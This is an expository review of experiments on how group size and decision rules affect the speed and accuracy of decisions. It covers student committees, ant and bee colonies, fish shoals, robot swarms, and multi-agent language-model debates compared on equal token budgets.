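After serving on the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates, the economist Alan Blinder thought that committees were slow to change course. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) tested this idea in two experiments, each with 20 groups of five students. The version published under the same title in 2005 reaches the same conclusions.

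In the first experiment, students drew balls from a computerised urn that began with equal numbers of red and blue. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the students had to guess which. They earned 60 points for a correct guess and lost one point for each draw between the change and the guess. They were penalised similarly for guessing before the change. Each student played both alone and in a group, so Blinder and Morgan could compare every group with its own members.

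In the second experiment, students set the interest rate in a simulated economy. At a random moment, a hidden shock pushed unemployment up or down, and the students had to respond by changing the rate. Their score depended on how close they kept unemployment to 5% and inflation to 2% over 20 simulated quarters. Blinder and Morgan measured delay as the number of quarters between the shock and the first rate change, and accuracy by whether that change was in the right direction.

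| | Average delay | Right answer or direction | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, alone | 6.40 draws | 84.3% | 83.7 |
| Urn, group of five | 6.60 draws | 89.3% | 86.8 |
| Interest rates, alone | 2.45 quarters | 84.3% | 85.3 |
| Interest rates, group of five | 2.30 quarters | 90.5% | 88.3 |

Groups were more accurate than individuals in both experiments, and neither difference in delay was statistically significant. Blinder and Morgan calculated that no strategy could average more than 89.25 points in the urn game, so the groups' average was more than halfway from the individuals' average to that limit.

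Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the interest-rate game with 252 students at Berkeley. Groups scored 86.6 and individuals 81.1, and both waited about 3.3 quarters before acting. After allowing for the members' ability, groups of eight scored only 1.3 points more than groups of four, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups with a designated leader, the member who had scored highest alone, did no better than groups without one.

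Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, ran a similar game for the Bank of England with 170 London School of Economics students in 34 committees of five. Each member voted for an interest rate at a separate computer, and the median vote became the committee's rate. The score again measured how closely the committee kept the economy to its targets, but on a harsher scale. Lombardelli and colleagues did not formally test whether committees were slower.

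Committees averaged 68 and individuals 41, but the 41 includes the students' first attempts, and the students improved with practice. When they played alone again after the committee rounds, they averaged 51, which reduces the committees' advantage from 27 points to 17.

Committees gained part of this advantage by outvoting weak players. The third-best member of each committee scored about 55 in the later individual rounds, four points above the average member. Lombardelli and colleagues attribute much of the remaining 13 points to members learning from one another and pooling their judgement.

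That probably overstates the role of learning. Suppose five players each choose a bad interest rate in two quarters out of ten, and no two do so in the same quarter. All five would score poorly alone, but the median vote would be sensible in every quarter, even if nobody learned anything. Reshidi and colleagues' study uses simulated groups to address this kind of problem, but the same method would be hard to apply here because each interest-rate decision changes the economy the players face next.

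The committees in London scored no better when members could discuss their votes (67) than when they couldn't (69), and the difference is small enough to be chance. Members saw the same data and one another's votes in both cases, so they may have had little to add by speaking. A committee in this position could save time by skipping discussion.

### Why these groups were not slower

Blinder and Morgan measured how long groups took to decide in draws and quarters rather than minutes. They didn't time the groups but were "quite certain" that the groups took longer by the clock. Their 2008 article defends the measure by saying that "no one cares about how many hours the committee meetings last". That is reasonable for a central bank, which may lose a lot by waiting another three months for data and little if a meeting overruns, but less so for a group that has to act within minutes or pay for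 its members' time.

Average delay can also hide differences in timing. If one player guesses two draws before the change and another guesses 14 draws after it, their average delay is six draws, the same as if both had guessed six draws after it. Groups had fewer extreme delays than individuals. In the first interest-rate experiment, the standard deviation was 2.75 quarters for groups and 3.50 for individuals. Groups may have done better partly because they restrained members who would have acted much too early or too late.

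The groups also had little to argue about, because their members saw the same data, wanted the same outcome and received the same score. Blinder and Morgan report that once three or four students agreed, the others almost always went along with them immediately. This helps explain why groups in the urn game were no slower under unanimity (6.34 draws) than under majority rule (6.85 draws).

In Reshidi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, unanimity took twice as long as majority rule. Blinder and Morgan's students talked face to face and stayed in the same group for dozens of rounds, whereas Reshidi and colleagues' participants changed partners every round and saw only which button the others had pressed. This may explain the difference, since it is easier to hold out against strangers when you see only their votes than against four people at the same table. But the two experiments also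 differed in their tasks, payments and group sizes, so the effect of conversation remains uncertain.

### When members buy their own information

Members could not free-ride in the experiments above, because everyone saw whatever evidence the group obtained. By contrast, Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues (*Ignorance and bias in collective decisions*, 2020) studied committees whose members could each buy a private piece of evidence before voting. The price varied between members, and nobody knew the others' prices.

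Members were more likely to buy evidence under majority rule than under unanimity. The theory predicts this, because a single vote changes the outcome less often when any member can veto a decision. On the earlier panel of three engineers, each vote changes the outcome 48% of the time under majority rule. That would fall to 26% if declaring the pump faulty required all three votes and the pump was equally likely to be faulty or sound.

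So under unanimity, groups gathered more evidence when everyone watched the same screen, because the most demanding member could keep the group waiting, but less when members bought evidence privately, because each could leave the work to someone else. A firm that wants a well-informed panel therefore needs to know whether its members will study the evidence together or separately before it picks a voting rule.

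Elbittar and colleagues also found a mistake that the theory had not predicted. Many members voted without buying any evidence, when they should have abstained and left the decision to those who had some. If one member of three has evidence that is right 60% of the time and the others abstain, the committee is right 60% of the time. If the others vote at random instead, it is right only 55% of the time. The evidence then adds five percentage points of accuracy instead of ten, so everyone has less reason to buy it. In the experiment, participants who voted when uninformed were less likely to buy evidence.

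Groups can instead vote on whether to obtain information for everyone. Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026), in *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, compared people's votes with what they would pay for the information themselves. Relative to that amount, people were more willing to vote for information when the group disagreed more before receiving it and would disagree less afterwards. This makes sense because members who expect the information to persuade their opponents gain more from it than someone deciding alone.

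### When members hold different facts

In many real groups, members have different information before they meet. Psychologists study this with a design called the hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. The experimenters divide the facts so that each member's share favours the wrong option, while all the facts together favour the right one. Stasser and Titus asked groups to choose between candidates for student president, and most groups with divided facts failed to choose the best one.

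A small example shows why a time limit is dangerous for such a group. A committee of three must choose between two job applicants, Adams and Baker. All the members know the same two points in favour of Adams, and each also knows a different point in favour of Baker. If every point counts equally, Baker is better by three to two, but each member sees a lead of two to one for Adams. If they voted immediately, all three would choose Adams, the weaker applicant.

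All three members will prefer Baker only if the group hears all three of Baker's points. If the group has time for all five points, it will succeed. If it has time for only four, in random order, its chance of success is 40%, and if it has time for only three, the chance is 10%.

The true chances may be lower, because any of the three members might raise a point that everyone knows. If each point's chance of coming up next is proportional to the number of members who know it, the group succeeds only 9% of the time with four points and 1% with three. Shortening the discussion by a fifth can therefore lead the group to the wrong decision. In the jar experiment, by comparison, stopping a few seconds early made very little difference.

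Early agreement is a poor reason to stop in this situation. A rule that ends discussion once everyone agrees would prevent any discussion here, and requiring unanimity would offer no protection. Lombardelli and colleagues mention two older studies consistent with this. In experiments from 1971, Hall found that the best groups on complex tasks were often those that agreed least at the start. Janis found in a 1972 study of US foreign policy that close-knit groups with a strong leader could make decisions that most members opposed, especially under time pressure. The best safeguard was a frank exchange of views at the start of the meeting.

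A committee with only a few minutes could apply this advice by asking each member, before anyone names a favourite, for one fact that the others may not know. In the example, three short statements would be enough to show that Baker is better.

### Small sums, students and small groups

The participants had little money at stake. In Reshidi and colleagues' experiment, the difference in net value between unanimity and majority rule under sequential sampling was about 2.4 cents a round. In Blinder and Morgan's urn game, a correct guess was worth 12 cents, and the groups' advantage over individuals was worth about 0.6 cents a round. People might wait longer, or defend their opinions more stubbornly, if a mistake could get them fired or send someone to prison. The experiments can't show whether thresholds would still fall when the stakes are that high.

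The results also depend on who takes part. Berkeley students who played the interest-rate game alone scored about four points less than Princeton students on the same software, and waited about 0.75 quarters longer before acting. They also gained more from working in a group. Experienced central bankers might gain less, because the group would have fewer bad decisions to correct. But because their training and theories differ, they might learn more from one another than students who have taken the same introductory course.

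Applying these results to larger groups is also risky. The mechanical effect of unanimity should grow with group size, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very demanding. If one person in ten insists on a posterior of at least 0.90, a group of three has a 27% chance of including such a person, while a jury of twelve has a 72% chance. The haste under majority rule is harder to predict. In a group of three, either of the other two members can end the round once the first has voted. In a group of nine, four more people have to agree, so each member may feel less need to hurry, or may hurry more for fear that the others will decide without them.

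## Experiments with ants, bees, fish and robot swarms

The students in the laboratory experiments could lose only small sums by deciding badly. A colony of ants that moves into a poor nest may not survive, so animal groups show how decisions change when time and accuracy both matter a great deal. Robots have nothing at stake, but researchers write the robots' rules and can change them one at a time.

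### How an ant colony chooses a nest

Biologists have studied house-hunting closely in the rock ant, *Temnothorax albipennis* (*Leptothorax albipennis* in older papers). A few of a colony's workers are always looking for better sites, according to *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*. A scout who finds a promising cavity inspects it and weighs many of its features. If she approves, she recruits a nestmate by tandem running, leading her slowly to the site so that the nestmate learns the route. The nestmate can then inspect the site and recruit others. Ants recruit sooner to better sites, so numbers grow faster there.

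Scouts also notice how many nestmates they meet at the new site. An ant needs about two minutes to judge whether the number has reached a quorum. If it has, she stops leading tandem runs and starts carrying nestmates to the site, which is much faster. She then stops checking the number and keeps carrying nestmates even if experimenters have emptied the new nest.

*Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration* reports that only a third of a colony's workers recruit during a move. The slow tandem runs teach the route to these workers, so the passive majority never has to learn it. The procedure also needs very little communication, because the number of ants at a site shows how many found it acceptable. No ant has to visit every site or report her assessment.

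### Lower quorums in harsh conditions

Nigel Franks and colleagues showed in 2003 that rock ants lower their quorum in harsh conditions. Colonies chose a nest faster than in benign conditions but were worse at telling good nests from poor ones. The colonies had found all the available nests before they began to move, so they erred by misjudging nests rather than by missing them. With a lower quorum, the choice depends more on the judgement of a few ants.

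Because the experimenters set the conditions, they could conclude that harshness caused the faster and less accurate choices. It is harder to tell how much of the change came from the quorum, because colonies may also send out more scouts in an emergency, as *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* points out. In one set of its simulations with 100 ants, more scouts made the colony both faster and more accurate, although other settings produced a trade-off between the two. A colony that lowers its quorum and sends out more scouts might therefore lose less accuracy than one that only lowers its quorum.

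The quorum also helps the colony carry out the move, according to *Speed versus accuracy in decision-making ants*. A colony might lower the quorum to shelter everyone sooner, even if it needed to be as sure of its choice as before.

### How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest

When honeybees leave their old hive, they gather in a temporary cluster while scouts look for a new home. *Polya's Bees* (Golman, Hagmann and Miller, 2015) summarises the process, much of which Thomas Seeley and colleagues worked out. About 5% of the bees are scouts. A scout who returns from a good site may perform a waggle dance that shows the others where it is, and she dances longer for a better site. More bees then visit the site and assess it themselves before deciding whether to dance. Once about 30 to 40 scouts are at the same site, they return to the swarm and lead it there.

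Bees and ants both recruit more visitors to good sites, and both act once they reach a quorum, without waiting for every scout to agree. A bee's dance can reach several bees at once, while an ant's tandem run reaches only one other ant. *Speed–accuracy tradeoffs in animal decision making*, by Chittka, Skorupski and Raine, reports that a bee swarm can still take several days to decide.

Seeley and Kirk Visscher tested whether the quorum triggers the move. They offered swarms a single nest box in one trial and five boxes close together in another. The scouts spread out among the five boxes, so a quorum took longer to form in any one box, and the swarm took much longer to prepare for take-off. This is more direct evidence about the quorum than a comparison of harsh and benign conditions, because the extra boxes delayed the quorum while changing little else.

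### What a higher quorum buys

Golman and colleagues model both ants and bees with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour represents a site, and each ball represents a scout that supports that site. Whenever someone draws a ball, they put it back and add more balls of the same colour, with more added for better sites. The process ends when any colour reaches the quorum.

Suppose two sites have one scout each. On every trip home, a scout from the better site brings back two recruits, and a scout from the worse site brings back one. The table shows what happens under three quorums. Its unit of time is the average interval between one scout's trips home.

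| Quorum | Chance of choosing the worse site | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 29% | 1.04 |
| 9 | 23% | 1.44 |

Raising the quorum from three to nine only about doubles the decision time, because recruitment speeds up as more scouts join in. But it removes less than a third of the errors. If the first few trips happen to be to the worse site, recruitment magnifies that site's early lead, and a higher quorum only partly corrects this.

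Golman and colleagues also found that mistakes become more likely at a given quorum as the number of sites grows, so a colony with many options needs a higher quorum and more time to stay equally accurate. A site that scouts sometimes rate highly and sometimes poorly is also less likely to be chosen than one with the same average quality that always seems fairly good.

*Quorum responses and consensus decision making* (2009) argues more generally that animals can use quorums to stay together, choose well and adjust the balance between speed and accuracy. It defines a quorum response more broadly, as a sharp increase in an animal's probability of doing something as more of its companions do it.

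### Why an adjusted quorum need not be the best one

Colonies that lower their quorum in harsh conditions are probably changing it in a useful direction, but this doesn't show that they choose the best quorum in either harsh or mild conditions.

In the urn example, suppose that the colony loses 1 if it lives at the worse site and 0.05 for each unit of delay. Of the three quorums in the table, nine is the best, with an expected loss of 0.30 compared with 0.37 for a quorum of three. If harsh weather raises the loss per unit of delay to 0.20, a quorum of three becomes the best, but at 0.10 nine is still the best, and a colony that dropped to three would be too hasty. An observer who saw only that the colony had lowered its quorum and made more mistakes couldn't tell whether it had adjusted correctly or been too hasty.

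The loss from a mistake is also hard to measure, because a colony can move again. *Anna R Dornhaus*, the BIO5 research institute's page on a biologist who studies these ants, describes colonies that kept surveying after a hurried move and left an intact nest when they found a sufficiently better one. If a second move halved the loss from choosing the worse site, the best quorum would be three even with a delay penalty of 0.10.

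Franks, Richardson and colleagues point out in *Speed-cohesion trade-offs in collective decision making in ants* that a group may have to give up speed to stay together, as well as to choose accurately. A quorum that looks too high for choosing a nest could be sensible if it prevents the colony from splitting between two sites.

Some colonies can avoid part of the trade-off by preparing. *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering* criticises earlier experiments for assuming that ants start gathering information only when they have to decide. Ants that had explored the sites before they needed to move could be faster, more accurate and more cohesive. The best quorum for a colony caught unprepared may therefore be higher than necessary for one that already knows the area.

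Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues make a theoretical case that insect colonies could decide efficiently. *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* compares a colony with a primate brain, in which separate groups of neurons gather evidence for each option until one group reaches a threshold. With the right settings, simple models of the brain's process can match Wald's sequential test. But that test tracks one option's lead over the other, while a simple quorum counts only the supporters of one site. A quorum of nine is met whether the rival site has eight scouts or none.

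To show that a quorum is optimal, researchers would have to measure how well colonies do in the long run under higher and lower quorums. An easier test is to change the penalty for mistakes and see whether accuracy changes with it. Chittka and colleagues report that individual bees choosing between flower colours became more accurate, and usually slower, when experimenters penalised errors.

### Fish that decide faster in larger shoals

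A colony that lowers its quorum decides faster but less accurately. Ward, Herbert-Read and colleagues found that mosquitofish in larger shoals decided both faster and more accurately. *Larger groups make better decisions* (2011), a University of Sydney news release, describes their experiment. Fish swam down a Y-shaped channel with a replica predator in one arm, and the correct decision was to take the other arm. The researchers tested single fish, pairs and groups of four, eight and sixteen.

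Single fish were right about 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Groups of eight or more were right almost 90% of the time and typically took less than half as long. Ward's explanation is that more fish are watching for predators, and the others react quickly once one spots the threat. Lone fish may often have failed to notice the predator.

A short calculation supports this. Suppose a lone fish avoids the predator if it notices it and otherwise picks an arm at random. To be right 56% of the time, it must notice the predator 12% of the time. If each fish notices the predator independently, and the whole shoal follows any fish that does, accuracy rises quickly with group size. The table compares this accuracy with that of a majority vote among fish that are each right 56% of the time, with ties settled at random.

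| Shoal size | Accuracy if one fish can alert the rest | Accuracy by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 61% | 56% |
| 4 | 70% | 59% |
| 8 | 82% | 63% |
| 16 | 94% | 68% |

Only shared vigilance comes close to the observed figure of almost 90%. It also explains the speed, since the first of eight fish to notice something will usually do so earlier than a lone fish. A majority vote loses most of this advantage because it gives a fish that has seen the predator the same weight as one that is guessing.

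The experimenters chose the group sizes, so they could conclude that larger groups caused the improvement. They could not separate shared vigilance from other possible causes, such as fish being calmer in company, and they don't know exactly how the fish pass on the alarm. Because one arm always held a predator, following the first alarmed fish was also much safer than it would be in a river where most disturbances are harmless.

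Korbinian Pacher and colleagues studied false alarms in wild shoals of sulphur mollies, small fish that live in a sulphurous Mexican river. Neumann summarises the work in *Better together*, a press release from a German research institute. The mollies dive together when something disturbs them, and they keep diving in waves if they treat the disturbance as an attack. In more than 200 events, the researchers compared how the fish responded to harmless passing birds and to attacks by great kiskadees, which skim the surface almost silently.

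Larger shoals of mollies responded more strongly to real attacks but no more strongly to harmless birds, and they decided sooner whether to go on diving. The largest shoals recognised nearly every kiskadee attack. Models in which animals flee when their neighbours flee predict that false alarms will spread further in larger groups unless the animals raise their thresholds for fleeing, so the mollies must have some way of keeping false alarms from spreading. The shoals contained up to hundreds of thousands of fish, too many for each fish to count how many others were diving.

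*Better and faster collective decisions by larger fish shoals in the wild* reports this field study, which examined whether false alarms cancel the benefits of sharing information. The results suggest that they don't, at least in this river. However, nobody assigned the fish to shoals of different sizes, and large shoals might gather where birds are easier to see. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the mosquitofish experiment that size itself caused the improvement, but better evidence that the benefit exists outside a laboratory.

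Groups of the same size can also differ in speed. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* tested 121 shoals of guppies in a similar Y-shaped maze, using fish from lines bred for a large or small telencephalon, the front part of the brain. Shoals of fish with a larger telencephalon decided faster. Since the researchers controlled the breeding, the difference probably comes from the brain or from another trait that changed with it.

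### When small groups are more accurate

Shared vigilance works because different fish may notice different things. Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, examined what happens when some of the information is the same for every animal. In their main model, each animal follows either a cue that every animal samples separately, such as a faint smell, or one that looks the same to all of them, such as a landmark. The group then adopts the majority's choice.

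Suppose a shoal is choosing between two feeding places, and each cue points to the right one 60% of the time. Each fish follows the smell with probability 0.75 and the landmark otherwise. In a very large shoal, 45% of the fish follow the smell to the right place. If the landmark is also right, the 25% who follow it join them, and the right place wins with 70% of the votes. If the landmark is wrong, the right place gets 45% and loses. The shoal therefore chooses correctly only when the landmark is right, which is 60% of the time, even though only a quarter of the fish follow it.

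Smaller shoals can do better because their make-up varies by chance. Sometimes more than half of the fish get the right answer from the smell, and then the shoal is right whatever the landmark shows. Accuracy is 60% for one fish, 64% for three and 68% for seven. It peaks at 71% for 21 fish, then falls to 66% for 101 and back towards 60% in larger shoals.

As a group grows, its accuracy approaches 100% only if the separate cue alone can produce a correct majority. This requires pr to be more than one half, where p is the probability that an animal follows that cue and r is the cue's reliability. In the example, pr is 0.45. If the smell were right 70% of the time, pr would be 0.525, and a very large shoal would almost always be right.

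Kao and Couzin calculated that this condition holds for half of all possible pairs of reliabilities if animals always follow the more reliable cue, and for 18% if they follow each cue in proportion to its reliability. It never holds if they pick a cue at random. These figures weight every pair equally, so they don't measure how often large groups do badly in nature.

In another of their models, each animal samples the same cue separately, but a current or gust can make that cue better or worse for the whole group at once. If the swings are large enough, a very large group is right only as often as conditions are good. Accuracy in this model usually peaks either for a lone animal or for an extremely large group.

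These results assume that the animals vote by majority, that each follows a single cue, and that they don't change how they use the cues when the group grows. If they could learn that the landmark tends to mislead everyone together, they could follow it less often in large groups. Kao and Couzin knew of no direct test of whether animals can detect this. The mosquitofish did not seem to vote by majority, because a single fish that saw the predator could apparently redirect the whole shoal.

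Many animals live in small groups, and biologists usually explain this by the drawbacks of living with others, such as competition for food. Kao and Couzin's models show that small groups could be best even without these drawbacks, but not that this is why any particular species lives in them.

### A hundred robots choosing a site

Researchers know the rule that each robot follows, whereas they have to infer it for animals. They can therefore be sure that a change in the robots' rule caused a change in the result, although this doesn't show that any animal uses the same rule.

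*Collective decision with 100 Kilobots* (Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues, 2016) adapted the honeybees' method to a swarm of very simple robots. A Kilobot is 3.3 centimetres across, moves on vibrating motors at up to a centimetre a second and sends infrared messages over about 20 centimetres. The researchers placed 100 of them in the middle of an arena between a red site and a blue site. The red site had twice the quality of the blue one, and the goal was for most of the swarm to choose it. At the start, half the robots favoured red and half favoured blue.

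Each robot repeats the same cycle:

- It travels to the site it currently favours and measures the quality there.
- It returns to the middle and broadcasts its opinion for a time proportional to that quality.
- It collects the opinions of nearby robots, adds its own and adopts the majority view, keeping its current opinion if there is a tie.

Robots that favour the red site broadcast for twice as long as those that favour the other site, so if the swarm is evenly split, about two thirds of the messages at any moment are for red. No robot has to compare the two sites, and the errors in their many separate measurements average out.

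In an earlier version of the method, each robot copied the opinion of one random neighbour, a rule known as the voter model. Valentini and colleagues compared this rule with the majority rule using equations and computer simulations. The majority rule was faster but less accurate, and this trade-off depended mainly on the number of neighbours whose opinions a robot collected. The majority rule's speed made the experiment with 100 real robots practical, and that experiment showed that the method works with noisy sensors and clumsy movement.

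### Why careful pooling can fix a mistake in place

It may seem odd that robots make worse decisions when they listen to more of their neighbours. The model by Reina and colleagues explains why. It has a single number, α, for the error that members make in pooling others' opinions, which is high when they put in little effort. If a share x of the votes goes against a member's opinion, the probability of switching is

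½ + ½(2x − 1)^α when x is more than one half, and ½ − ½(1 − 2x)^α when it is less.

At α = 0, members always adopt the majority view. At α = 1, they switch with probability x, as if copying one random vote. At much higher values, they switch almost at random. If 60% of the votes are against a member, for example, the probability of switching is 1 at α = 0, 0.6 at α = 1 and 0.52 at α = 2.

Suppose the worse option has 90% of the better one's quality, and members vote in proportion to the quality of the option they favour. If only 20% of a large group favours the better option, it gets 21.7% of the votes. If every member counts all the votes and follows the majority, they all choose the worse option. If they each copy one random vote instead, 21.7% of those who update choose the better option, up from 20%. Its share keeps rising slowly until the whole group favours it.

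With perfect pooling, the better option wins only if it starts with more than 47% of the members. If Q is the worse option's quality divided by the better one's, the better option wins from any mixed starting point when α is between Q and 1/Q, here 0.9 and 1.11. Above that range, the group stays split. Reina and colleagues simulated 500 members, 100 of whom favoured the better option at the start, and the outcomes closely matched these predictions. The range is wider when the options differ more, running from 0.5 to 2 if the worse option has half the quality of the better one.

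Moderate effort makes the decision slower. If the group starts evenly split, the better option gets 52.6% of the votes. With perfect pooling, everyone who updates then chooses the better option, but only 52.6% of them do if they each copy one vote. Support for the better option therefore grows 19 times as fast at first under perfect pooling.

Copying a single vote works well only in a large group, because luck matters more in a small one. If ten members start evenly split between these two options, a random-walk calculation shows that copying leads them to the better option only 63% of the time. In the model, perfect pooling would choose the better option, since that option already has most of the votes. Moderate effort is therefore most useful for large groups that may have started out favoring the worse option and have time to wait.

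### Restricting communication so that a swarm can change its mind

After a swarm settles on the best site, another may become better. In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) found that robots adapted to such changes better when their communication range was shorter. The published code covers experiments with real Kilobots, simulations of their physics, simpler simulations and equations, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a single kind of model.

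When robots follow a majority rule, hearing more opinions can make it harder for the swarm to switch to a better site. Suppose 10% of the robots have discovered that a new site is now the best. A robot that hears three random opinions has a 2.8% chance of hearing a majority for the new site. With nine opinions, the chance falls to 0.09%.

Short-range communication is a disadvantage if it prevents robots from receiving useful information. Valentini and colleagues warn that robots with the same opinion may cluster together, which slows the decision and can leave the swarm permanently divided. They programmed their Kilobots to keep moving around the central area so that opinions stayed mixed. The best range depends on how well the robots mix and how often the environment changes. The University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* gives the example of a swarm that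 monitors a forest fire and has to redirect help when the fire changes direction. There is more reason to limit communication in such a swarm than in one that makes a single permanent choice.

### Robots that decide when to stop exploring

Robots can also choose for themselves when to stop gathering evidence. In *Speed-vs-Accuracy Tradeoff in Collective Estimation*, Raoufi, Hamann and Romanczuk (2022) simulated a swarm that had to estimate the average strength of a signal, such as the concentration of a spill, across an area. The robots wander separately, then share their measurements with those nearby. If they start sharing too soon, they have all measured roughly the same place, but wandering for too long wastes time and may take them out of contact.

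The best time to switch between these stages depends on the area, which the robots don't know in advance. Raoufi and colleagues therefore gave each robot its own stopping rule. The robot records the highest and lowest readings it has found and calculates the midpoint between them. When that midpoint has stayed nearly constant for long enough, the robot stops exploring and starts sharing, and it can't switch back.

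The rule needs no central controller and almost no memory. However, a robot's midpoint also stays the same while the robot wanders around a large uniform patch, so the robot may stop before reaching somewhere different. Requiring the midpoint to stay steady for longer makes this less likely, but every robot then explores for longer, even where there is nothing more to find.

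## Experiments with groups of language models on equal budgets

Groups of language models are easier to study on a fixed budget than groups of people, ants or robots, because the software that runs a model can count every token the model reads or writes. In these experiments, an agent is a copy of a language model with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. By counting tokens, researchers can give a group of agents and a single agent the same budget, ask both the same questions and compare how often they are right.

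Many of the studies use one of two procedures. In self-consistency, one model answers the question several times independently, with some randomness in its wording, and the most common answer wins. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote.

### How unequal budgets flattered groups

Many studies compared a debate with a single answer from the same model. A debate in which five agents each answer twice produces ten answers, and in the second round each agent also reads the other four agents' answers. If the group does better, the reason may be the extra computation rather than the discussion.

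Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent answers would use as many tokens as a debate. For K agents and T rounds, the number is

k = KT + (T−1)K(K−1)r,

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. Suppose that the question and each answer take 500 tokens, so r is one half. Five agents debating for two rounds then use 10 + 5 × 4 × ½ = 20 answers' worth of tokens, or 20,000. A fair test on tokens would compare this debate with a vote among 20 independent answers.

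Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a group of models had done better than a single answer from one model. In 53 of those, the group did no better than one model that answered several times.

One of the nine, by Choi, Zhu and Li, shows how this happens. Across 14 pairs of models and question sets, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among the five agents' first answers 74.7%. Debate looked useful compared with a single answer, but on average the group would have done better by voting without any discussion.

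The vote used much less computation than the debate, yet the comparison is still fair. If the vote is at least as accurate, the debate's extra computation has achieved nothing. But a debate that beats a vote using less computation might lose to one using the same amount.

### One agent against five kinds of group

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested single agents and groups with the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding the question and the final answer. The questions came from the FRAMES and MuSiQue collections and required finding several facts in sequence, such as a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then that town's founder. Another language model graded the answers.

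A single agent could use the whole cap. The groups split it between their working members, and in each group a further agent produced or chose the final answer. There were five designs:

- **Sequential:** a planner divides the question into steps, and agents work through them in turn.
- **Parallel subtasks:** a planner divides the question into separate parts, and agents solve them at the same time.
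- **Parallel roles:** two solvers, a fact-finder and a sceptic all work on the whole question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

The table shows average accuracy over both collections and four models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
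|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Parallel roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a single agent beat every group by at least three percentage points. With 10,000, the single agent scored less than a point higher than it had with 1,000, and its lead over three of the groups almost disappeared. Four agents sharing 1,000 tokens get only 250 each, but sharing 10,000 gives them 2,500 each, which is more than most of them can use.

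Actual token use differed even when the caps were equal. On MuSiQue with a cap of 1,000 tokens, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent wrote about 260 tokens of visible reasoning, while the sequential group wrote about 530. The single agent was right more often (33.1% compared with 28.7%). Gemini's own count of thinking tokens is approximate, so these figures are less reliable than those for the open models.

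The groups' success at 100 tokens is probably not evidence that teamwork helps. Tran and Kiela note that such a small cap leaves no room for useful reasoning by either a group or a single model. The cap also didn't count the text of answers, and because a group writes several answers before its final one, it may have had extra room to reason.

The single agent and the sequential group often succeeded on different questions. Of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted, both got 265 right, the single agent alone got 124 and the group alone got 72. The group considered about twice as many people, places and things, which helped when the single agent had searched too narrowly. But the group also drifted from the question more. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the group's reasoning but not in its final answer.

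### Why passing messages can lose information

Tran and Kiela attribute the single agent's advantage to information that groups lose when they communicate. Let C be everything in one agent's record, including its earlier reasoning, and let M be the messages that a group passes on. If M is produced from C, then by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about the correct answer than C does. Anyone who has C could write out M and then answer as the group would, so the best possible use of C is at least as accurate as the best possible use of M.

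The proof is sound but doesn't show which arrangement is better on a given budget. It compares ideal readers, who extract all the information in what they see, but real models don't do this. Writing out the messages would also use tokens.

If this argument is right, groups should catch up when a single agent makes poor use of its record. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text that Qwen3-30B-A3B received, with a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent still beat the sequential group when they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but the group did better at 70%. Breaking the work into steps may have helped the group separate the remaining clues from the noise. Deleting 70% of the tokens or adding irrelevant sentences didn't put the group ahead, so a long or incomplete text is not enough to make a group worthwhile.

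### When reading leaves less room to reason

In a debate, each agent has to read its colleagues' answers, and more colleagues means more to read. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, model what happens when an agent's reading and reasoning come out of the same fixed allowance, called the window. The room left for reasoning is

g = W − q − c − (n−1)m.

W is the window in tokens, q is the length of the question, c is a small fixed overhead, n is the number of agents and m is the length of one agent's message. Each extra agent therefore leaves every other agent with m fewer tokens for reasoning. In the tree model of Liu, Kong and Pei, by contrast, each agent's allowance for its own work stays the same as the group grows.

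An agent with too little room can't finish its solution, while one with plenty gains nothing from more. Nguyen and colleagues describe this with an S-shaped curve for the probability that one agent is right:

p(g) = p_max × g^κ/(g^κ + g₀^κ).

Here p_max is the agent's accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is the amount of room at which accuracy reaches half of p_max, and κ sets how sharply accuracy rises around g₀. In the cases checked, g₀ was close to the median length of a complete solution.

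The next step is the vote. On a question with many possible answers, the correct one can win even if fewer than half the agents choose it, as long as it beats the most popular wrong answer. Let w be the share of wrong answers that go to that rival. The correct answer's average lead is then

δ = p − w(1−p).

The best group size is the one that maximizes δ times the square root of the effective number of votes.

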